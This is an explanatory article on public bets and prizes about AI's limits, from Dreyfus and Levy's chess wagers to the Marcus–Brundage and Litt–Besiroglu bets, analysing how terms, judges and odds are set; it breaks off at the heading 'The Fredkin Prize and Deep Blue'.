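# The record of public bets and prizes on what AI cannot do

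## The claims, and the ways people stake money on them

Since the 1960s people have publicly staked money on the claim that a machine cannot do some particular thing, such as beat a chess master, pass for a human in conversation or write a first-rate mathematics paper. Some bet against a named opponent, while others put up a prize or challenged anyone to prove them wrong. The record of these wagers is unusual because the people making them have to say in advance what would count as losing, which people who forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI) seldom do.

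Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician who had often pushed back against AI hype, made such a bet in March 2025 after arguing on X with Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Besiroglu staked $250 that by 2030 an AI system would be able to write a paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, and Litt staked $750 that none would, as Patchen Barss recounts in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. Litt thought AI would quite likely help with such a paper by then, but he doubted that it could produce one alone. Eleven months later he already expected to lose, according to *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. He conceded in early August 2026, although the *Annals* had still not accepted an AI-written paper. OpenAI had just announced a new model's solutions to ten open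 questions, and Litt thought the rest would follow very soon.

Litt knew the subject. He was doubtful because the models of early 2025 seemed to him to know everything, yet they were not doing the very good mathematics that a human with that much knowledge would have done. He concluded that they lacked some necessary abilities. He told Barss that the models acquired some of those abilities far more easily than he had expected, and turned out not to need others.

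His side of the bet was a negative capability claim, a statement that a machine, or a class of machines, cannot do a given task now, by a date, or ever. The doubter bets that the machine will fail, and the backer bets that it will succeed. The terms are the written conditions that decide who wins: the task, the pass mark, the date, the systems allowed, the number of attempts, the judge and the payment. A party who admits defeat before the date, as Litt did, makes an early concession. A bet is open if its date has not come and neither side has conceded.

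### Four scopes

Claims about what AI cannot do vary greatly in scope. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who became the best-known critic of early AI, made claims of three different scopes in a single report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

The narrowest kind of claim is about how one system performed in a particular test. Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) reported that a chess program by the AI pioneers Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. Later machines cannot make that claim false. A critic can only object to the test, for example by arguing that the programmers had not finished debugging.

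Some pages later Dreyfus wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess". This was a claim about every existing chess program, so one good program would refute it, and it goes out of date whenever somebody writes a better one.

A claim about any system by a given date also covers machines that nobody has yet built, so the doubter needs a view of how fast the field is moving. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor made one in 2002, which Press and Appearances' *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reproduces: "By 2029 no computer — or machine intelligence — will have passed the Turing test." (In a Turing test, a judge who can only exchange written messages tries to tell a machine from a person.)

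Dreyfus went further. He held that whole areas of intelligent activity "lie beyond the capacities of digital computer programs", and that progress there would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, of which the human brain was the only prototype. His claim applies to any digital computer, present or future.

If no machine will ever do a task, then none will do it by 2029, none does it today, and the one being tested in the laboratory will fail. But that one machine's failure doesn't imply any of the broader claims. Waiting can't confirm that no machine will ever do the task either, because that requires an argument that covers machines nobody has imagined. A few such arguments exist. In 1937 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no digital computer, however large its memory, can correctly answer every yes-or-no question about what other computers will do. He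 later warned against making much of this. A different machine may well answer the question that defeats the first, and nobody has proved that human minds escape limits of the same kind.

People change the scope of a claim as they argue. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), accused Dreyfus of this in a long, angry draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He said Dreyfus had collected the technical difficulties that Newell and Simon had reported for particular programs and declared them "absolute obstacles for all possible programs". The memo also describes a shift in the opposite direction. Papert had arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. When a newsletter printed the game beside his sentence about amateur chess, Dreyfus protested that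 he had stated a fact and made no prediction.

He had some right to say so. *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) dates his sentence to 1965 and the game to 1967, and Dreyfus freely called himself a rank amateur. Papert replied that the report used the sentence to support its conclusion that chess programming was close to its limits. The sentence gave that conclusion little support if it described only the programs of 1965, and if it meant more, it looked wrong within two years.

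The optimists of the time were no better at predicting dates. In 1957 Simon predicted that a digital computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years for IBM's Deep Blue to beat Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol less than twenty years after that (Wright 2026, *NYU Mathematician Embroiled in AI Controversy Says the Machines Have Won*). Dreyfus was right to mock Simon's timetable, but wrong to list chess and Go among the activities that digital computers could not master.

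### Turing's list of 1950

"Ever" claims are older than the bets. Turing (1950) collected several under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities", in the paper that proposed his conversation test. In each, the speaker grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far, but says that nobody will ever make one do X.

Turing listed sixteen things a machine would supposedly never do. Six are traits of character or appearance: being friendly, kind, beautiful or resourceful, and having initiative or a sense of humour. Three concern pleasure and love: enjoying strawberries and cream, falling in love, and making somebody fall in love with it. The other seven are closer to abilities: learning from experience, using words properly, telling right from wrong, thinking about itself, behaving in as many different ways as a man, making mistakes, and doing anything really new.

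Turing observed that people usually gave no support for their claims about what machines cannot do, and he thought most of these claims came from unconscious induction. A person sees thousands of machines that are ugly, built for one narrow purpose, and useless for even a slightly different one, and concludes that all machines must be like this. Turing attributed many of the limitations to an accidental feature of the machines people had seen, their tiny storage capacity. Until shortly before he wrote, a capacity of even a thousand digits was very rare. He compared the reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly.

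Turing also showed how an "ever" claim can grow out of a modest one. In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, "has no pretensions to originate anything". Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had not ruled out a later machine that could originate something. She had described one design on the evidence available to her. By 1950 a variant of her remark held that no machine could ever do anything really new.

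Turing answered several of the sixteen claims on his list one by one. He wrote that a machine could pass for human at arithmetic by making deliberate mistakes, and that a program that predicted the effects of changes to its own structure would in some sense have itself as its subject. He did not expect such answers to persuade many people, because listeners who are told how a machine could do one of these things tend to find the method "really rather base". Doubters can always respond this way when nobody has defined success in advance. Turing's list doesn't define it for kindness or any other item, so two people would have had to agree on a test before they could settle a bet on it.

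### Bets, prizes, contests and dares

Many recent wagers concern large language models, which are AI systems that developers train on very large amounts of text to continue text, and often train further to answer questions, reason and use tools. A prompt is the text that a user gives such a model. The same model may fail with one prompt and succeed with another, or fail once and succeed on the next try, so a single wrong answer supports only a claim about that system as tested. A test set, or benchmark, is a fixed collection of questions or puzzles that researchers use to score AI systems.

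People have staked money on what these and earlier machines cannot do in five main ways.

| Device | Who pays | Who decides | What it means if no machine succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet between named people | The loser | The two parties, or a judge they agree on | The doubter wins on the date |
| Standing prize | A sponsor | The sponsor, or judges the sponsor appoints | The money stays where it is; the task may be too hard, or few people may have tried |
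| Contest with human judges | The organiser | Judges who examine the entries | No entry convinced those judges; the organiser may still reward the best one |
| Prize tied to a test set | A sponsor | The score, under the sponsor's rules | No entry reached the mark within the rules; a system that the rules exclude might have |
| Cash dare | The person who makes the offer | Usually the same person | Nobody who saw the offer managed it while it stood |

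A bet is the only arrangement in which both sides risk money, and the only one sure to put a doubter's name on record. A standing prize offers money to whoever first makes a machine do the task, and its sponsor may well hope to pay it out. So an unclaimed prize does not necessarily mean that anyone believed the task was impossible.

The arrangements for bets vary. Litt and Besiroglu worked out their terms on X, with Litt himself as the judge of whether a paper met the standard. Kapor made his prediction on Long Bets, a public register that Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly founded in 2002 to encourage responsibility in prediction, as Kelly explained in *The Million Dollar Long Bet*. Kapor's opponent was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and $20,000 is at stake. Under the rules in KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), the winner chooses a charity to receive the money.

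On Long Bets, whoever makes a prediction pays a $50 fee, and each side of a bet then stakes the same amount, at least $200, for at least two years, according to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. The foundation that runs the register holds the money, reviews the terms, resolves disagreements and keeps half of the investment returns. Under the assumptions in *Long Term Bets*, that share comes to about 41 per cent of the money over a thirty-year bet.

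A standing prize can stay open long enough to attract kinds of contestants its sponsor never had in mind. In 2007 the physicist Garrett Lisi offered $100 to anyone who found sign errors in his online physics notes. The offer had nothing to do with AI, but in September 2026 the money was claimed by an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps. Lisi describes this in FQxI's *I Paid the Clanker*.

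Sponsors of test-set prizes worry instead about contamination, which means that a system may have learned from the questions or their answers. They commonly keep the deciding questions secret for that reason. A cash dare is a short-lived offer to anyone who can make an existing AI system do what the offerer says it cannot. It can end within days because it concerns only systems that people can already use. None of the five devices can establish that no machine will ever do a task, because a doubter can win only for the period that the terms cover.

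### Why people bet in public

The economist Alex Tabarrok gave the usual defence of betting on claims in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). The forecaster Nate Silver had offered a bet to a critic of his election model. The public editor of the *New York Times*, which hosted Silver's blog, called the offer a bad idea that would help people paint him as a partisan. Tabarrok answered that Silver should be willing to take either side at his model's odds, and could toss a coin to decide which. He argued that bets cost people who talk loosely more than people who know what they are talking about, so a willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief.

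In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013), he added a second argument, that betting makes people think more carefully and express themselves more precisely. This is the stronger argument for bets about AI. Someone who says "AI cannot do real mathematics" can keep saying it whatever AI achieves. To bet on it, Litt had to specify a journal, a year and a level of cost, and include the word "autonomously", so everyone could see afterwards whether he had been right.

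The standard objection is that the sums are too small to show what anyone believes. Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-blogger, compared small personal bets to loyalty to a sports team, where the reward is mostly pride. Another economist, Noah Smith, used himself as an example in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013). He had bet one colleague, at 50 to 1, that American inflation would pass 5 per cent, and had then given another colleague odds of 25 to 1 that it would not. He would win 25 pizza dinners if inflation passed 5 per cent and break even if it didn't. He had made the first bet largely to publicise how low inflation was, and the second so that he could write about it.

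Tabarrok replied that few bets allow this trick, since most have no opposing position to buy. That seems right for a bet about what a program will write by 2030. But doubters of AI are prone to a non-financial form of hedging. Litt told Barss that he would have preferred to win for the sake of his bank balance, but that for science it was probably better that he lost. Someone who would be glad to see the machine succeed has some consolation if he loses, and so can bet against it a little too freely.

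Bryan Caplan, an economist who has made many public bets, answered the objection about size on Econlib (2010). A reader had told him that a couple of hundred dollars is nothing to a professor and that he should come back with $25,000. Caplan replied that if the money were nothing, professors would bet readily, but getting them to do it was "like pulling teeth". He argued that they were staking their reputation as well as the hundred dollars. A commenter, Zac Gochenour, responded that if reputation is the main stake, the money adds almost no information. Gochenour's argument is stronger. A stake of a few hundred dollars cannot show how sure the doubter was. The odds are a better guide, since at three to one Litt could expect to profit only if his chance of being right was above 75%.

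Caplan grants in Bet On It's *What a Bet Shows* that one win may be luck, and that a person who loses at 1000 to 1 may only have been foolish about the odds. He trusts long records, such as his own 14 wins out of 14. Another of his readers worked on a trading floor where people who earned far more than professors would bet each other a quarter, and one trader taped the quarters he won above his desk. The reader wrote that the amount hardly mattered because the value lay in the contract, which made people spell out what they thought would happen and when.

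## How the terms of a bet are written

The terms of a bet have seven parts, from the task to the payment. If any part is vague, the two sides often notice only when a machine has done something close to the task and they disagree about whether it counts.

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October, published nearly all seven parts of their bet. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If it can do seven or fewer, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks. They agreed that eight out of ten would be strong evidence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the power and flexibility of human intelligence.

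Marcus and Brundage took the tasks from lists Marcus had drawn up for earlier bets. They left out anything physical, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they did not want the result to depend on advances in hardware and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. They described four tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as needing expert ability, and four as pushing the most proficient humans to their limits, which fits the order of the list.

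| Task | Human yardstick | Words the judges must interpret |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film without reading reviews, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Ordinary adults | "know when to laugh" |
| 2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adults | "reliably" |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries without hallucinations (made-up statements) | Ordinary adults | "engaging" |
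| 4. Learn the basics of a new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adults | "almost any" |
| 5. Write legal briefs without inventing cases | Experts | "cogent, persuasive" |
| 6. Write more than 10,000 lines of code from a plain-language description or by talking with a non-expert | Experts | "reliably", "bug-free" |
| 7. Write books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | The best humans | "Pulitzer-caliber" |
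| 8. Write screenplays with little or no human help | The best humans | "Oscar-caliber" |
| 9. Make scientific discoveries with little or no human help | The best humans | "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber" |
| 10. Convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | The best humans | "arbitrary" |

### The task and the pass mark

Some predictions are too vague to bet on. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts, includes Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year. The reviewer marked it mostly false, but added that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to evaluate. A system can be better than everyone at one task and worse than most people at another, and the word "smarter" doesn't specify how to weigh the two.

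The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company, HOC, would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems as competently as he could in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, and he called this definition objective. The proofs would be easy to check, but the standard was Taelin's own ability, which a challenger would have had no independent way to measure.

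Marcus's solution was to replace general intelligence with a list of tasks, so the difficulty now lies in setting the pass mark for each one. Some of his pass marks are absolute. If "bug-free" and "arbitrary" are taken literally, a single error is enough for the machine to fail, and no amount of testing can prove that it succeeded.

A problem with the proof task emerged almost at once. A published proof usually relies on earlier theorems, so a system might have had to convert many other papers before it could start on the one in question. Daniel Litt, the mathematician who later bet on the *Annals*, raised concerns about how the challenge was built and discussed it with Ernest Davis, the New York University computer scientist who had framed it. Marcus and Brundage then softened it. The AI now has to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The papers may use only theorems and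 definitions that are already in libraries of formal mathematics, or that somebody could trace back to those libraries by reading at most N more pages. Marcus and Brundage left N to be announced.

The softened version is still demanding because the AI has to get all 20 right. A system that converts 95% of such papers would pass about 36% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times). It would need to convert nearly 97% of them to have an even chance of passing.

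Tasks at the other extreme can be judged only by taste. Pulitzer and Oscar juries disagree among themselves every year, and "caliber" does not require a prize. Tasks 7, 8 and 9 all depend on "caliber". Brundage cannot win with the other seven tasks alone, so he needs the judges to give him at least one of these three. One reader of the announcement thought that the three verged on superintelligence and told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal. Another thought the books and screenplays could be feasible.

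The terms of a bet can be precise and still badly chosen. Tamay Besiroglu, Litt's opponent, had earlier taken the doubters' side himself. He and Matthew Barnett bet that at most one of a list of milestones would be reached by the end of 2025. The milestones included scores on test sets and a robot washing dishes in under 120% of the average human time. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett wrote that they would very probably lose. He said he had not thought carefully about the milestones and had not noticed that, on existing trends, they would lose unless progress slowed a lot.

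### Date, systems, attempts and budget

A deadline is of little use unless the parties also agree on what must have happened by then. A forecaster predicted in January 2026 that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she thought the prediction had clearly failed, but when she scored it she found the result more ambiguous, as she explained in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). A proof can be written, accepted and published in three different years. Marcus and Brundage avoided this problem by asking only whether the ability exists by the end of 2027, and their judges can take months after that to decide.

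The terms also determine which systems count. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet with Michael Vassar over the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. The parties started from the conditions of an existing question on the forecasting site Metaculus, but dropped its requirement that the AI be open-source. Under that requirement, the person betting on AI would have lost if only a private system had won the gold medal.

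Marcus and Brundage did not want ten completely separate systems to do the ten tasks. They allowed some tailoring, since good screenwriters have also seen films, but ruled out a system built at great expense for one task. The judges decide how general a winning system has to be.

It can also be unclear what counts as part of an AI system. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces two scores for the model, 63% under one set-up and 99% with new software connecting it to the test. The outcome of a bet on whether "Astra" could pass 90% would have depended on whether that software counted as part of Astra.

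The gap between those scores comes from elicitation, which means getting a system to show what it can do through prompting, tools, more attempts or more computing time. Terms that don't fix the amount of elicitation leave the result open to dispute. When AI companies reported their Olympiad results, the contest's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that his organisation could not validate their methods, including how much computing they had used and whether humans had helped. The mathematician Terence Tao said that what AI can do depends on how people test it (both in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*).

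First Proof, a challenge that puts mathematics problems to AI systems, changed its rules after the first round because no independent observer could check that humans hadn't helped. Anyone could try any system on the problems in that round. Nature reported that for the second round the organisers ran the models themselves, without human help, and had 30 mathematicians vet the answers.

The number of attempts allowed can by itself decide a bet. If a system converts 80% of the papers in Marcus and Brundage's proof task on any one try, its chance of converting all 20 with one try per paper is about 1%. With three tries each, the chance rises to about 85% if its failures are independent. The computer's check would show which attempts had worked, though somebody would still have to confirm that the formal statement matched the paper's. Marcus and Brundage did not say how many tries the AI gets.

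Brundage's bet sets a budget of roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work for each task, because the bet is about what is technically feasible at modest cost. A task can count as done even if nobody has built a system for it, so Brundage won't lose just because, for example, nobody could make money from it. Barnett and Besiroglu, who bet as doubters, had no such clause. Barnett thought they could still win if people stopped publishing scores on the test sets they had named, even if AI had become good enough for them to lose.

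The clause is hard to apply, though, because nobody will spend a million dollars on a task to settle a bet with $22,000 at stake. Unless a company does the work for its own reasons, the judges will have to estimate what a machine could have done, and reasonable judges may reach very different estimates.

### The judge

Marcus and Brundage named no judges in their announcement and left the choice to mutual agreement. The panel has broad discretion and may consult anyone it likes. That suits a list that uses subjective terms such as "engaging" and "Oscar-caliber", but it also means nobody can predict how the panel would rule on a close case.

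In the $500 Olympiad bet, the parties decide the outcome themselves, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rules if they disagree. The creator of the Manifold prediction market *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* planned to settle it by "general consensus". He admitted that this was not very well defined and said he would not bet on it.

In *Betting on bets* (2021), Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker explained that their betting column in *AI Magazine* measured opinion by the share of papers at major AI conferences that supported each side. This meant that no one person made the decision. But the three editors also complained that AI research reports almost nothing but positive results. If they were right, a count of papers will favour whoever bet that the machine would succeed.

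The wording of a bet can differ from its intent, and every arrangement needs a way to handle that. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* notes that prediction market users have a rude word, "rulescuck", for someone who predicts events correctly but loses on a technicality. Litt conceded his bet before its wording required him to. Marcus and Brundage gave their judges wide freedom to apply the intent of their bet. This works if both sides trust the judges, but it doesn't help outsiders check the result.

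The economist Benjamin Moll, the philosopher William MacAskill and three others wrote a bet in August 2026 that hardly needs a judge. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if real US output per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15% above the highest level reached a year or more earlier. Otherwise Moll and Andrew Ho win. The figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the US agency that measures national output. Measuring from the earlier peak keeps a rebound after a recession from counting, and the population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the bureau's third estimate, and later revisions do not reopen the bet. The fast-growth side staked $60,000 against $240,000, with both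 amounts rising with consumer prices. The parties have yet to choose an arbiter for disputes, and nobody holds the money. The larger drawback is that the bet measures AI only indirectly. A machine could do all ten of Marcus's tasks without raising output per person by 15%, and a boom with some other cause would win the bet for MacAskill's side.

### Where the ten tasks stand

The Marcus–Brundage bet is still open. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. On 3 September 2026 he wrote in his post on Astra that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. His count does not settle the bet, because he is one of the parties and the judges must decide whether a task is feasible within the budget.

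Task 4, on video games, looks closest to being met. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, and called this effectively human parity. Those levels test the same skill as task 4, learning an unfamiliar game quickly, but it remains unclear whether small puzzle worlds can represent "almost any" video game.

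AI has advanced fastest in mathematics. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to settle the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem in algebra. Weeks later came the ten OpenAI solutions that led Litt to concede. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* describes these solutions, which included proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. So AI can write formal proofs of new and difficult results. The proof task requires a slightly different skill, converting published human proofs into formal ones, and the 20-paper test would measure it directly.

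Whether such results also meet the discovery task depends on the word "paradigm-shifting". Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that one can check that the answer is correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." A judge who agreed with him might call the result a great solution but not a paradigm shift. Mathematics also has no Nobel Prize, so the judges would first have to decide that a theorem can be a scientific discovery of that calibre. In October, after OpenAI released many more results, Marcus (2026) argued in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the company had disclosed too little for anyone to tell whether the method would work outside mathematics. The judges may consider how general the system is, but Marcus's doubt on that point is no reason to deny that the problems were solved.

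Four tasks depend on accuracy about texts, films and people. On 2 September Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, gave not making things up as an example of what people can usually do and machines still struggle with. Read strictly, the terms would fail a film summary, obituary or legal brief for one invented detail. A more lenient judge would want an error rate, which the terms don't give. The novel task has a similar gap because it depends on the word "reliably". The obituary terms are also stricter than they look, since an added note asks for the length and quality of obituaries in the *New York Times*, which few ordinary adults could match.

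The wording of the code task is also a problem, because tests can find bugs but can't show that none are left in 10,000 lines. The judges will have to decide how thoroughly to look. There is no agreed test for the books and screenplays, so Marcus and Brundage will learn the standard for those only when the judges apply it.

If the judges gave Brundage the games, the proofs and the discoveries, he would still need five of the other seven tasks. He can still win the bet without the books and the screenplays, but only if he wins everything else, including the discoveries.

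### Payment and odds

The stakes in a bet show how sure each party would have to be in order to expect a profit. Write *p* for the chance that Brundage wins. He gains $2,000 with probability *p* and loses $20,000 with probability 1 − *p*, so he breaks even when 2,000*p* = 20,000(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%. The general formula for this break-even chance, the implied probability, is

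implied probability = own stake / (own stake + other party's stake).

Marcus's break-even probability is 2,000 / 22,000, or about 9%. He added a note to the bet advising readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds, and he was right, because someone who gave himself either a 10% or a 99% chance of winning would have accepted his side. Brundage's stake is far more informative, because it makes sense as a money bet only if he was at least 91% sure of winning.

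Other forecasters thought Brundage was much too confident. In January 2025, 54 of them gave him a 17% chance of winning on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, which implied an expected loss of about $16,000. Yet forecasts on related Metaculus questions were 99% for an AI reliably answering questions about a novel before 2030, and 90% for one converting arbitrary proofs into symbolic form. The forecasters doubted that AI would do eight such tasks together, and two years sooner.

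The payment clause makes the stakes weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence. Both men promised to give their full amounts to charity whoever wins, so Brundage will give away $20,000 either way and the bet decides only who picks the charity. The 91% figure still holds if he puts no value on money given to Marcus's choice. If he values it nearly as much as money given to his own choice, he risks much less than $20,000 and could reasonably have bet with less confidence.

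### Offers that nobody took up

Many proposed bets never find a second party. In May 2022 Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet against it. Marcus reported in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell had suggested using Long Bets. Under the terms in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022), AI would have to do at least three of five things: understand films, understand novels, cook competently in any kitchen, write long bug-free programs, and convert arbitrary proofs. Marcus put up $100,000, the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched it, and other supporters took the total to $500,000. Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet beside the one between Kapor and Kurzweil, but Musk did not reply.

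Four of those five tasks reappear in the Brundage bet, but there the backer needs eight to win. A machine that could do three of the five and nothing else would have counted as AGI under the 2022 terms but would fall well short under the 2027 terms. Neither pass mark is obviously right, and someone who accepted Musk's forecast could fairly have objected to either.

Marcus tried again in April 2024, when Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. He set out the challenge in an open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. He offered $1 million, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the stake to $10 million. Marcus reports in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that the *Wall Street Journal* asked Musk's staff about the offer and got no answer. He adds that in Musk's place he wouldn't take the bet either. On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted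 that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus says he offered $1 million again and got no response.

Musk's silence shows that he did not care to be held to Wadhwa and Marcus's terms, but it is not an admission that he doubted his forecast. Someone who thinks that AGI will "most likely" arrive by a date should expect to profit from an even-money bet on it. But Wadhwa and Marcus themselves called half a million dollars "chump change" for Musk, so the money gave him little reason to answer, and he had never agreed that their tasks defined AGI.

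Researchers with far less money have been nearly as reluctant. Welty and colleagues started their column in 2018 and found that everyone approved of scientific betting but almost nobody would bet. In about three years they published three full bets, on voice interfaces, autonomous weapons, and whether AI would outgrow the need for human labelling of data. They got these bets by "direct, in-person arm twisting", and a column editor was a party to one of them. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz contributed ten predictions for others to challenge, but nobody did.

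The editors offered three explanations for why scientists rarely bet. Each bettor has about a 50% chance of being publicly wrong, an unusual risk in a science that mostly publishes successes. Bets take time and earn little credit, since careers depend on papers and citations. And scientists learn to test hypotheses, but not to find the points on which they really disagree with a colleague.

The editors report that each bet they published took several months to write, and that stating the disagreement often changed it and sometimes changed what the two sides believed. Fear of embarrassment probably also discourages people from betting, though it did not stop Litt or Brundage, who both bet at odds that would make a loss look worse. Either way, people who bet in public are a small, self-selected group, and their claims are more carefully worded than most of what others say about AI's limits.

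## Bets and prizes over board and card games

Bets on board and card games need little of the drafting that Marcus and Brundage had to do, because the rules define the task and a match decides the winner. The human opponent usually has a rating or a title, which shows roughly how hard the test is. Programmers who want to prove a doubter wrong can also enter their programs in tournaments for years before the deciding match. Monty Newborn, a computer scientist at McGill University, told Science News (1997) that good ideas in computer chess passed from one generation of programs to the next, while bad ones died out.

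The parties to a bet on a board or card game must agree on how many games the machine has to win and what computer it may use. Somebody must also persuade the owner of a strong program to enter it. The outcomes of several well-known wagers depended on one of these details.

### Dreyfus and Levy

Hubert Dreyfus never staked money on chess, and his loss to Mac Hack in 1967 settled little because he had set no terms. His larger claim, made in a 1965 report, was that strong players first zero in on the part of the board that matters, guided by a vague awareness of the whole position, and only then count through possible moves. He thought that a digital computer could only count, and that the number of moves to consider would soon overwhelm it. Mac Hack's single win over Dreyfus, an amateur, could not refute that argument.

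The first famous bet on the subject came a year later, in August 1968. At a party in Edinburgh, David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, played a friendly game against John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and leading AI researcher. McCarthy lost, and said that a computer program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), Levy offered to bet him £500 that he was wrong. Their host, Donald Michie, head of the University of Edinburgh's department of machine intelligence, took half of the bet.

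Levy had easily beaten one of the existing programs a few weeks earlier. He told Newborn in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006) that he was then earning £895 a year, so he was risking more than half his salary. Because the stakes were equal, each side needed only to think it was more likely than not to win, and Levy says he was certain he would.

Three more stakes followed. Seymour Papert, who had arranged Dreyfus's game against Mac Hack, wanted to bet that Levy would lose within five years. Levy said this would be unfair to Papert, and they settled on the ten-year bet for £250. Ed Kozdrowicki, one of the programmers of the chess program COKO, added another £250 in the early 1970s. In about 1974 Michie raised his share from £250 to £500, with a side bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program Michie had helped develop. That brought the total to £1,250, and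 nobody wrote the terms down. (The original £500 was worth $1,250 in 1968, so the two figures are easy to confuse.)

Levy's confidence grew during the bet. In 1973 he wrote that he would still win if the period ran for another ten years. He doubted that a program would become an International Master, the title below grandmaster, before 2000, and he wrote that an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book". His reason was that he had seen no conceptual progress in more than twenty years.

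The deciding match took place in a soundproof glass booth at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto in August 1978. Levy played a program by David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University. Levy and Newborn both call it Chess 4.7 in the interview, as does the museum's *Levy's Bet*. A museum photograph, *International Master David Levy ponders next move against CHESS 4.6*, has the wrong version number, probably because Chess 4.6 had won the world computer championship in Toronto a year earlier.

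The program could calculate every short sequence of moves but little beyond that, so Levy planned to check for tricks three, five or seven moves deep and otherwise play moves whose purpose would appear only much later. He overdid this in the first game and barely drew, then won the next two comfortably. In the fourth he tried sharp, tactical chess, and the program "just killed" him. He returned to his plan and won the fifth, which gave him the match by 3½ to 1½ with one game unplayed.

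A program beat Levy in one chess game before the deadline. Everyone involved understood the bet to mean a match, although McCarthy had spoken only of a program that could beat Levy, and a strict reader might have demanded the money. McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid in good humour. According to Levy, Kozdrowicki never paid, so Levy collected £1,000 of the £1,250.

In a letter sent with his cheque, McCarthy wrote that he didn't mind losing, because he had expected Levy to lose to an intelligent program. All the real progress had come from brute force, which means examining a huge number of positions with little understanding of any of them.

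Levy then bet the computer scientist Dan McCracken $1,000 that no program would beat him in a match for another five years. He won by beating Cray Blitz, the reigning computer champion, 4–0 in 1984, although one of the four games may have been a forfeit after a hardware fault. By then he could see the programs catching up and did not want to bet again. Instead he offered $1,000 as a prize, with no deadline, to the first team whose program beat him in a match, and *Omni* magazine added $4,000. In late 1989 Deep Thought, built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, beat him 4–0 in London, the score he had predicted.

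His 1973 forecast was right about himself, since he would have won a bet extended to August 1988 with more than a year to spare. He was much less accurate about programs in general, and his forecast about the world championship was proved wrong within 24 years.

### The Fredkin Prize and Deep Blue

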